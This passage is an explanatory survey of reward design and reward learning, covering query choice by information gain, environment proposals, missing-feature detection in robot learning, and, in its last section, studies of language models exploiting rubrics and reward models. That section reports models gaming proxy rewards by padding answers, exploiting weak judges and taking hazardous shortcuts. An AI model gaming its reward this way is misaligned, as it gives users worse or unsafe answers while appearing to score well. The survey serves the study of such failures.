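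The assistant can learn more by leaving the best option out of its question. It offers Alice two rewards, one that leads to the $6 flight and one that leads to the $8 flight. She likes neither, but the $8 flight is one point better for her, so she picks that reward with probability 0.73. Someone who doesn't mind overnight flights would pick it with probability 0.12. If Alice picks it, the probability that she minds overnight flights rises from 49% to 85%.

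Even a perfect designer reveals only her favourite when she chooses from the full list, so three flights give three possible answers. Asking her to compare pairs can reveal her whole ranking, which could be any of six. Small questions also reduce the risk that the assistant is wrong about which options she is choosing from, since it picked them itself.

#### Which question to ask

Mindermann and colleagues choose each question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the true reward:

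gain = H[answer] − E[H[answer given r*]]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and 0 if the answer is certain in advance. The first term measures how unsure the agent is about what Alice will answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be, on average, if it knew her true reward.

For the choice between the $6 and $8 flights, the first term is 0.98 bits and the second is 0.68, so the expected gain is 0.30 bits. Asking Alice to choose from all three flights again would gain only about 0.02 bits, because the agent already expects her to pick the $7 flight.

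Without the second term, the agent would waste questions on choices that Alice would make at random. If two rewards led to flights that she liked equally under every candidate for her true reward, her answer would be completely unpredictable, with an entropy of 1 bit. But it would be just as unpredictable to an agent that knew her true reward, so the information gain would be 0.

Information gain is a standard criterion in statistics and machine learning, and researchers now also use it to teach language models to ask better questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models on examples from a Bayesian agent that chooses its questions by information gain, but the skill did not carry over to tasks left out of training.

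#### Two kinds of question

In a discrete query, the designer picks the best of K reward functions. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 rewards from a pool of 100, too many to check each time. Mindermann and colleagues build the query greedily, repeatedly adding whichever reward raises the expected gain most, which takes about 500 checks. A small pool is enough because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. The agent works out the behaviour for every reward in the pool beforehand, so it does no planning while Alice waits.

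Discrete queries can be hard to answer if the rewards differ in many ways. A feature query instead lets Alice set the weights of one to three features while the agent keeps the others fixed. She might move a slider and watch how the behaviour changes.

What the agent can learn from Alice's answer depends on the weights it fixes. Suppose it fixes the price weight at −1 per dollar and the stops weight at 0, and asks her to set the weight for overnight flights. Any weight above −2 leads to the $6 flight and any below −2 to the $8 flight, so she faces the same informative choice as before. If the agent fixes the stops weight at −5 instead, every weight above −6 leads to the $7 flight. Alice would be happy with that flight, so the agent would learn only that she doesn't mind overnight flights enough to give it up.

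#### Results with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested these queries in two simulated domains, each with 20 features. In one, the agent picked one of 100 flights with randomly generated features. In the other, called Chilly World, it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 objects. The features were its distances from the objects, and it had to stay near the hot ones and away from the cold ones. In both domains, the agent asked 20 questions in a single training environment. After each question, the researchers measured its regret in 100 test environments.

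The first experiment compared small random queries with full inverse reward design, in which the designer chooses from all 10,000 possible proxies. Larger queries taught the agent more at first, but after about five questions, the agent that used small queries had lower regret. By then, both agents had mostly found the best behaviour in training, and only the small queries could still reveal how the designer ranked the other behaviours.

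Choosing queries by information gain lowered regret further, and the difference grew as uncertainty fell. The greedy method did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries. Feature queries worked well with only one free feature. Choosing which feature to ask about was enough to get good results, and tuning the fixed weights as well gave the best results.

The simulated designer answered large queries as reliably as small ones, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. Later studies would have to test whether people can accurately compare second-best behaviours. The agent would also misinterpret designers' answers if they judged the offered rewards by reading the numbers, as many of Booth and colleagues' participants seemed to do.

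### Letting the robot choose the environment

The robot eventually runs out of useful questions to ask about one environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes a new environment to the designer. She looks at what the robot would do there and revises the reward if she doesn't like the behavior. Ordinarily, she would come across such an environment by chance, perhaps after the robot was already in use.

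He and Dragan describe this as a decision problem for the robot. Its action is to add an environment to the set the designer has considered. It then observes the proxy she writes in response. Her true weights w* stay hidden throughout. The goal is to find the set of environments 𝓜 that leads to the best behaviour after deployment:

max over 𝓜 of E[R_w*(ξ_w,M)]

Here M is an environment the robot will meet in use, w is a reward drawn from the posterior after the designer has dealt with every environment in 𝓜, and ξ_w,M is the best path in M under w. The true reward R_w* scores that path.

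The robot can't calculate this because it doesn't know w* or where it will be deployed. Instead, it proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain. This is the same criterion as before, applied to environments instead of sets of rewards.

Suppose Alice's robot thinks lava is equally likely to be neutral (0), bad (−10) or good (+10). It would learn nothing about lava from another map of dirt and grass. A map with a short path over 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and a long path over 6 dirt cells, has an expected information gain of 0.87 bits. If Alice writes a proxy that leads the robot along the long path, the probability that lava is bad rises from 33% to 98%, assuming β is 1 and there is one proxy for each path.

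The robot can ask for a proxy that works in every environment so far or one for the new environment alone, the two kinds that Ratner and colleagues compared. To choose which environment to propose, it considers 64 random ones and represents its posterior by 500 sampled rewards. Solving a planning problem for each pairing of environment and reward, about 32,000 in all, took roughly four minutes in He and Dragan's driving task. To save time, He and Dragan also calculated the gain from each proposal as if the designer would reply with her true reward.

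#### The driving task

A simulated car had to merge into the leftmost of three lanes, with two other cars and two traffic cones nearby. Its reward had six features: speed, effort in steering and accelerating, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and straying off the road. The robot could propose any of about 274,000 starting arrangements of the cars and cones. He and Dragan measured regret on 500 arrangements sampled from another 91,000, which had a somewhat different distribution.

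With simulated designers, choosing environments by information gain led to significantly lower regret than proposing them at random or proposing the hardest ones, where cars and cones were closest to the robot's car. The average of the robot's posterior also did better than the designer's latest proxy. The simulated designers made many more errors than the robot's model assumed, so the method tolerated at least this kind of mismatch.

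The most useful environments were often uncrowded. On one nearly empty road, the current reward made the car crash into one of the two other vehicles. For each proposed environment, He and Dragan measured how much regret the current rewards caused relative to their average in deployment. The ratio was highest when environments were chosen by information gain. Although the robot had not searched for failures directly, the current reward is more likely to be wrong where plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, and the robot learns more from the designer's response there.

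Next, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards for the driving behaviour they preferred. They spent ten minutes getting used to the features, then went through four rounds with each way of choosing environments. No true reward was available this time, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as speeding, harsh acceleration, hitting a car and leaving the road. The rewards designed with information gain led to the fewest violations in new environments.

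The experts also rated how badly the car behaved in each proposed environment. In some of the worst-rated cases, the car broke none of the seven rules. For example, it sometimes passed so close to another car that it barely avoided a collision. A program that searched for rule violations, as some companies' testing systems do, would have missed these cases.

#### Asking for demonstrations instead

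Other researchers have used the same idea with demonstrations. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner picks mazes in which an expert shows it how to reach the nearest goal without touching lava. The learner located every goal square and most of the lava squares by choosing each maze based on earlier demonstrations.

That method picks environments where the learner's current reward is likely to do badly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* picks them by information gain instead. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten small artificial worlds and was then tested on 1,000 new worlds. The worst loss was 0.126 with information gain, 0.165 with the earlier method and 0.196 when the learner took the ten worlds in turn.

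In another test with 100 random mazes, the learner that chose mazes by information gain did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The first learner often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same.

The theory behind the method requires a warm-up phase, in which the learner samples every environment before it starts to choose. In the experiments, the learner did at least as well without one.

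### What questions about existing environments can't reach

Small queries let the agent compare more behaviours, but if no path in the environment crosses lava, the agent can't learn anything about lava's weight by comparing paths. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature absent from training, and suggest designing new environments as a remedy.

Choosing environments helps only if some environment on offer contains the feature. He and Dragan warn that their method works best when the development set covers everything the robot might meet, and that the robot may otherwise fail in ways nobody anticipated. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise. For rewards that are linear in known features, the loss in a new environment is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

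(d⋆ × d_U) ÷ N + g × B².

N is the number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of independent directions in weight space that the available environments can reveal, and d⋆ is a similar number that allows for noise. B is the maximum size of the weights. The number g measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. For Alice's robot, g is zero on a new map of dirt and grass with only familiar trade-offs, and positive on a map where the best route depends on lava.

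Questioning the designer is even less likely to uncover a feature that nobody has named. He and Dragan's simulator varies only the starting positions of two cars and two cones, so it will never generate a scene with a cyclist or a wet road. A feature query shows sliders only for features already on the list. If every candidate reward ignores a feature, the expected information gain from asking about it is zero.

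#### When the designer adds a feature

Alice may still think of a new feature while she watches the robot in an environment it has proposed. He and Dragan's appendix explains how to include it. Suppose she has written several proxies over d features and then adds a feature. For each earlier environment, the robot works out the path it would have taken under the proxy she wrote there and counts the new feature along that path. It then recalculates the posterior over d + 1 weights, using all the proxies so far. It can't continue from the old posterior, which covers only the original d weights.

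The recalculation also assumes that Alice could have used the new feature from the start, which may mislead the robot. Suppose an early map had a patch of mud that she overlooked, and her proxy sent the robot through it. When she later adds a mud feature, the robot infers that she doesn't mind mud, because it assumes she could have penalised mud in the old proxy. It would be safer to show her the old behaviour again before using the old proxy as evidence. He and Dragan describe the calculation but did not include new features in their experiments.

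#### Repairing the proxy

Another approach keeps Alice's proxy and corrects it where it leads to bad behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines the true reward as the proxy plus a correction g, which the robot learns from comparisons. In each round, the robot shows Alice paths produced by its current reward next to paths from a reference policy, such as an older controller, and asks which she prefers.

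If the designer prefers the reference path but the proxy ranks it lower, the method can correct the ranking by raising the reward for steps on that path or lowering it for steps on the other. It favours lowering, on the assumption that most faulty rewards are too high for something. Where the proxy already ranks the paths as she does, the method keeps g close to zero. Both tendencies fade over time in case the assumption is wrong.

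On tests derived from Pan and colleagues' flawed proxies, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Unlike inverse reward design, it doesn't assume that the proxy worked well in training. The correction is a neural network that takes the robot's state and action as input, so it isn't limited to the features Alice named. But her answers can correct the reward for lava only after she has seen the robot cross lava or something similar.

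#### Asking about situations that no environment contains

An agent can also ask about an outcome by describing it in words or numbers, without producing it. It could ask Alice whether she prefers a route over 6 dirt cells or one over 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, even if none of her maps has lava.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, build a method on such questions. First, one language model plays the person who wants the task done and another interviews it to produce a short list of features and a plausible range for each. The program then makes up pairs of outcomes within those ranges and asks about the pair on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree most. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

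In one test, a language model answered these questions from a written description of the goals for an insulin pump. The learned reward ranked real outcomes much as the true reward did, with a correlation of 0.85. When a language model wrote a reward directly from the same description, the correlation was 0.27. In a traffic task, the question-based method did worse than writing the reward directly on one of the two goals. The method has not been tried with people, who may find it hard to judge outcomes that could never happen.

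*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* also uses made-up comparisons, but starts with the designer's reasons. The designer lists what she wants and keeps asking why each item matters until she reaches goals that matter for their own sake. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks may both be ways of saving time. She then finds measurable features for these goals and removes the redundant features.

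To set the weights, the program chooses each question so that either answer rules out a large part of the remaining possibilities. If only one trade-off were unknown, ten questions that each halved its range would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. But the program treats every answer as correct, so one mistake can permanently exclude the true weights. An agent that models the designer with a finite β can recover from a mistaken answer. The paper reports no experiments.

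Both methods may produce a longer list of features than Alice would write alone, but the agent can ask about lava only if a person or language model has put lava on the list. Automated revision often doesn't add missing features like lava. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared, later rounds of revision brought less and less improvement, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

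## Can the agent notice and learn a feature it was never given?

An agent can question Alice only about features it already has. If a feature it lacks matters, it has to notice that its existing features don't explain what she does, and then learn the missing one. Settling the weight of a feature it has but has learned little about is a separate, easier problem. Researchers have built methods for all three tasks, mostly for robot arms that people teach by hand.

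### Noticing that something is missing

In the earlier example, the robot could not tell wet lawns from dry ones and became almost 99% sure that Alice minds it crossing grass. It had assumed that she picks the better proxy nine times in ten, which corresponds to a rationality parameter β of 2.2 if the better route scores one point higher.

If the robot instead estimates β from her proxies, the best fit is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41, because six of the ten led to a path around the lawn. The odds that she minds grass then fall from 81:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of about 69%.

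After 100 environments in the same proportions, the odds would be about 3,300 to 1 even at β = 0.41, so the robot would again be nearly certain of a wrong answer. But its estimate of β would still be 0.41. If Alice is normally careful, a value that low suggests the robot's features don't capture what she cares about.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a method. The robot keeps a joint posterior over the reward weights and β. If β is low for every candidate set of weights, no reward over the known features explains the person's input well. The candidate weight vectors all have length 1, so their values of β are comparable. The experiments use demonstrations and physical corrections, but Bobu and colleagues expect the principle to apply to other kinds of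 input, including proxy rewards.

Corrections are pushes that a person gives the robot while it works. The robot has to interpret them quickly, so Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, derived a shortcut:

β̂ = k ÷ [2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here β̂ is the estimate of β, u is the push, and ‖u‖² is the effort it took. The push u* is the gentlest one that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and k is how many numbers it takes to describe a push. The estimate assumes that people don't waste effort, so if a much easier push would have had the same effect on the known features, the person was probably trying to change something else.

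For example, suppose a robot carrying a cup has only one feature, its height above the table, and a push has a downward part and a sideways part, so k = 2.

| Push | Down | Sideways | Effort | Least effort for the same change in height | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly down | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Mostly sideways | 3 | 4 | 25 | 9 | 0.06 |

Both pushes lower the arm by the same amount, so a robot that assumes a fixed β would infer from either push that the person wants the cup nearer the table. A robot with a threshold of 1 would learn from the first push, but would ignore the second or ask what the person meant.

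In their experiments with corrections, Bobu and colleagues used a gradual version of this rule. They first collected pushes from 12 people, who tried to change a cup's height, its tilt or its distance from them. They then calculated β̂ as if the robot had been given different subsets of these features. The estimate was significantly higher when the subset included the feature that the person meant to change. Using the typical values for included and missing features, the robot could calculate how likely a new push was to concern a feature it had, and change its weights less when this was unlikely.

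Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each kind, the robot lacked the feature that needed correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β was significantly closer to the ideal path, measured in feature counts, than a robot with a fixed β. When the robots had the feature, they did about equally well. Participants reported less unwanted learning from the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because estimating β keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it what the person wanted.

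### When the confidence estimate is wrong

The 2020 experiments with demonstrations show two ways β can mislead. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature for what they were doing, and it spread its probabilities over all the candidate weights at the lowest values of β.

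The results were less clear when people demonstrated paths that avoided their bodies from a different starting position. Some of these paths happened to avoid the laptop too, so the robot confidently concluded that those people cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, regardless of the laptop, which produced a low β. The robot's overall confidence was low after all 12 demonstrations, so the variety among them partly corrected the mistake.

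The estimate can also be low when no feature is missing. The robot's height feature added up the cup's height at every step, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a series of mistakes. The robot identified the right weights only when it used all 12 demonstrations together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. The designers who ranked states one at a time might therefore also produce a low estimate, even if the robot had every feature it needed.

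Giving the robot more features makes it harder to detect that one is missing. As with Milli and colleagues' obedience test, a robot with many features can usually find some weights that explain any single input, so it needs more input, and more varied input, to rule out all possible weights.

A more basic difficulty for Alice's robot is that its estimate of β can fall only after she reacts to something the robot cannot describe. On a training map without lava, its features explain everything she does, so β is high, as it should be. She might later push the robot away from lava, but by then it would already be near the lava.

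### Teaching the missing feature

Once β̂ falls below the threshold, the robot could ask for more demonstrations and use deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to turn the robot's raw readings directly into a reward. This doesn't need a list of features, but the network has to learn what matters and, at the same time, how much it matters, and many different rewards can explain a handful of demonstrations.

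In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks about the missing feature separately. The person gives it a few feature traces, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

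She doesn't have to put a number on the feature at any point. The robot assumes only that its value falls along each trace, so every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 31 states therefore provides 31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465 comparisons. The robot trains a neural network φ to predict them, using the formula

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) ÷ [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))].

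For each pair, training minimises the penalty −log P, where P is the probability the network assigns to the correct order. If the network assigns 2 to the earlier state and 0 to the later one, P is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it swaps these values, the penalty is 2.13.

These comparisons don't relate one trace to another, so a second part of the training signal pushes the values at the start of every trace towards one another, and does the same for the ends. Ten traces provide 90 pairs of starts or ends. If a trace starts or ends partway through the feature's range, the person can indicate this with a percentage.

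The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of 0. It then uses the correction that prompted the question, which it can now interpret, to update the weight.

#### How well people could teach features

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm and six features. These included the cup's tilt, closeness to a laptop, and closeness to a person, with a wider zone in front of the person than at the sides. An expert gave the traces, and the researchers compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the robot to learn closeness to the laptop and height above the table. The hardest feature penalised passing over or between two objects, and the robot learned only its general shape.

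Twelve people new to the method then taught three of the features in a simulator, using a mouse, because the pandemic prevented a study with the real arm. They gave ten traces for each feature. The features they taught were much more accurate than untrained networks and did not differ significantly in accuracy from the experts' features. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which features to teach.

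#### Comparison with learning the reward directly

Bobu and colleagues compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, measuring how closely each learned reward matched the true one. In one set of tests, the robot was missing one feature, and in the other it started with no features and had to learn between one and three before combining them.

| What the robot had to learn | Who taught the features | Result compared with deep inverse reinforcement learning |
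|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert | More accurate in all three tasks |
| One missing feature | Newcomers | More accurate overall |
| Every feature | Expert | More accurate overall, with the clearest gains for two or three features |
| Every feature | Newcomers | No reliable advantage |

The direct method generally had more data, and when a single feature was missing, it also had access to the known ones. In the comparisons with newcomers, it learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, while the newcomers taught features with a mouse. The last row may therefore understate what newcomers could do in person. Still, errors in several learned features seem to add up, so teaching features separately looks most useful for repairing a nearly complete feature set.

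The person must also be able to show the feature by moving the robot. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort, and they expect abrupt features, such as strict limits, to be cumbersome to teach. To teach a lava feature, Alice might guide a robot, preferably a simulated one, from the middle of a patch of lava to the dirt around it. The network could learn to recognise lava only if the robot's raw readings differ between lava and dirt.

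Even when the raw readings contain the right information, the network may learn to rely on the wrong part. The arm's readings included both positions and orientations, and training on all of them led the network to rely on accidental patterns. The main results therefore come from training on only positions or only orientations.

### Finding features that people taught badly

A feature can also be underspecified because a person taught it badly. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances, even though she cares about the laptop as well. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality parameter:

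P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

If she pays no attention to the laptop, its β is 0, and her demonstrations are equally likely under every possible laptop weight. So the robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just isn't thinking about it.

The method looks for such features by measuring how much they vary across demonstrations. Suppose three demonstrations pass the laptop at 29, 30 and 31 centimetres. The variance is 1, which suggests that the person was controlling the distance. If they pass at 10, 30 and 50 centimetres, the variance is 400, and the reward weight for the laptop is probably underspecified.

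Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot needs to know how much variation is normal for each. Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators optimising each possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when it was being optimised and when it was not. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the variances in the real demonstrations.

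This test would probably not find Alice's lava problem. Every path on her training map has a lava count of 0, so the variance is also 0, which is what the robot would expect if she were carefully controlling the lava count. If the simulated demonstrators used the same map, the variance would be 0 whether or not they cared about lava, so it would not be evidence either way. Merker and colleagues list poor coverage of situations as one cause of underspecification, but their simulations test inattention. To find the lava problem, the robot would also need to check whether a feature could have varied.

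After finding a neglected feature, the robot names it and asks for more demonstrations. For example, it may say that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. It assumes that the person focused on the named feature in the new demonstrations and paid little attention to the rest, and it assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

In simulation, this generally recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed what it had learned before asking, or named the neglected feature. In the third condition it always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could detect which feature was neglected.

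The quality of the robot's chosen paths, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no explanation and by 0.016 when it showed its behaviour. The gain was small and depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the robot assumed that every demonstration taught all features equally well, quality fell by 0.017 after it named the feature. When it assumed under every condition that people had focused on the neglected feature, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the robot knowing what the person was paying attention to. Naming the feature also changed what people attended to, as nearly all of them reported emphasising it, whereas people who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

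### Asking about neglected features

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to give good ones. *Asking Smarter Questions*, which the same three researchers released in October 2026, instead has the robot show the person two paths and ask which is better. The robot first sorts its features into those the person taught well, those that are underspecified, and those that are irrelevant to the task. It uses variance to identify the underspecified features and a language model to identify the irrelevant ones.

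The robot then reshapes its posterior from the demonstrations before asking anything. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Feature | Group | Weight inferred from demonstrations | Weight before the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | Taught well | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from people | Underspecified | 0.0 ± 0.1 | Any allowed value equally likely |
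| Distance from an apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | Close to 0 |

Without this step, the robot would start out fairly sure that the person doesn't mind how close the cup comes to people, and it would use its early questions to correct that mistake. With the reshaped prior, most of its uncertainty is about how much the person cares about this distance, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it mostly shows paths that differ in their distance from people.

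The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks, carrying coffee past a laptop and carrying a utensil near a stove. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant features. Across all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the true reward with the reshaped prior was on average 13.0% higher than with ordinary preference learning after 5 questions, and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove task, when the teacher had neglected both the distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Reshaping only the irrelevant features helped less, so discarding misleading conclusions about the neglected features accounted for much of the benefit.

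If the robot wrongly classifies a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards what it had correctly learned. In the simulations, this lowered the reward at first, until answers to later questions made up for the loss.

#### When explanations narrow attention too much

The robot can also tell people which feature to focus on when they compare two paths. In a study with 12 people, both the reshaped prior and these explanations significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers gave the robot the correct groups, so these results show what it can do after a perfect diagnosis.

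In simulation, explanations had a drawback when only one feature was underspecified. The reward rose over the first few questions and then declined. The simulated person judged each pair by the named feature alone. If that feature was distance from people, she would usually prefer the path further from them. The agent could learn from her answers that distance matters, but not how much of it she would give up to protect the laptop.

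The robot also limits the length of its weight vector to at most 1. As her answers pushed up the weight for distance from people, the other weights had to shrink. For example, with two features, if one weight rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the other can be at most 0.6, even if its correct value is 0.8. The paper suggests widening the person's attention as the robot becomes more certain, but leaves open when and how to do so.

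Despite the decline, explanations helped in the study with people, possibly because participants still gave some weight to the other features. But some found the instruction awkward. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance them all. Participants' rankings showed no significant preference for explanations.

### Features proposed by language models

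Both of the 2026 methods start from a list of candidate features. A language model could write this list, and Merker and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2024), who obtained features this way from a general description of a task. The interview method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also starts with a list written by a model. This could help Alice, since a language model might list lava when she doesn't think of it.

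In their experiments, however, Merker and colleagues used the language model only to remove features. For the coffee task, they gave GPT-5.2 a description of the scene and asked about eight features, one at a time. They told it to approve a feature only if ignoring that feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to reject it if this was unclear. The irrelevant features were distances from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which are fairly easy to dismiss.

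This rule could reject a rare but serious hazard. Lava might fail the test because most journeys never come near it, and the robot won't ask about a feature the filter has removed. A more lenient rule would keep lava, but it would also keep more features that don't matter. People would then have to answer more questions, and the number of possible sets of neglected features doubles with each added feature, from 256 for 8 features to more than a million for 20.

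The October method tolerates the language model's mistakes better. The model estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, and the higher that estimate, the more strongly the robot pulls the feature's weight towards 0. If the model wrongly rates a feature as likely to be irrelevant, a person's answers can still raise the weight. But this works only if she considers the feature when she answers, and an explanation that directs her attention to something else may keep her from doing so.

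Even a complete list would only name the features, and the robot also needs a way to measure each one. In the simulated tasks, the software knows where every object is and can calculate the distances. A robot outdoors would have to recognise lava from its sensor readings. Once a language model had suggested lava as a feature, a person could use feature traces to teach the robot to recognise it.

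## Does the idea carry over to learned reward models and language models?

Alice could write a reward for her robot by counting cells. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a good answer to a medical question, so developers of language models use proxy rewards. One is a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's judgements to predict which answers they prefer. Another is a rubric, a written list of scored criteria that a second language model, the judge, checks one by one. Either can supply the score for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

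### Explicit and implicit features

A rubric usually has the same form as Alice's reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, write it as

r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢV(x, y, cᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ,

where x is the question, y the answer, cᵢ a criterion and wᵢ its weight. V is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets the criterion, and 0 otherwise. The criteria are therefore an explicit feature set. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 1 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for naming a usual treatment. An answer that does only the first scores 5/7, or 0.71. If it also recommends a dangerous drug, it still scores 0.71, because no criterion covers that.

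A reward network also has features, but they are unnamed. It typically turns the question x and answer y into a long list of numbers, its internal representation h(x, y), and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them, w·h(x, y). A designer can't read this list to check whether it includes what matters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) makes the list easier to interpret by training the network to represent each reward with a few hidden factors, and it also estimates how uncertain the reward is. The resulting model was harder to exploit than standard reward models.

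Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward networks, called an ensemble, and checking where they disagree. To save computation, the networks can share one representation and differ only in their last layers. But if that representation is the same for a safe answer and a dangerous one, each network gives both answers the same score, whatever its weights. A robot whose features don't distinguish lava from dirt has the same problem. Networks with separate representations can also miss the same dangers if they learned from the same judgements.

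Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) included an ensemble in a language model test in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The ensemble improved only slightly on the model they started from, and the test did not show whether shared blind spots were the reason.

A large language model's representation covers far more than Alice's list. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models text versions of small grid tasks without explaining the goals or rewards. The models recognised tiles marked L as lava, but in a task with a shortcut through a hazard, all four preferred the shortcut. GPT-5-mini earned 28.1 points on the visible reward and 13.4 on a hidden reward that also measured safety. These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, but the result shows that being able to recognise hazards doesn't guarantee avoiding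 them.

### How models exploit rubrics

A model can exploit a mistake by the judge or a gap in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by checking answers with a panel of three stronger models. With a weak judge, the whole panel rejected the credit for 39% of the medical criteria that the model newly got credit for early in training, and this rose to 65% as training went on. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

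Training with a stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions. Without a rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance encouraged the padding, though their evidence is a correlation. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong, and Alice overlooked lava for the same reason.

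Adding up the criteria can reward worse answers even if each criterion is sensible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics. Its score on the usual kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model could miss the most important decision and regain the lost points by giving easy advice. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

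To address this, the paper groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. An answer that meets two of a group's three equally weighted criteria earns nothing for the group instead of two-thirds of the points. A group's credit is also canceled if the answer commits a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. The doctors' score then reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's, while the rubric score rose to 35.0. The reward now depends on combinations of features, which a weighted sum of the separate criteria can't express.

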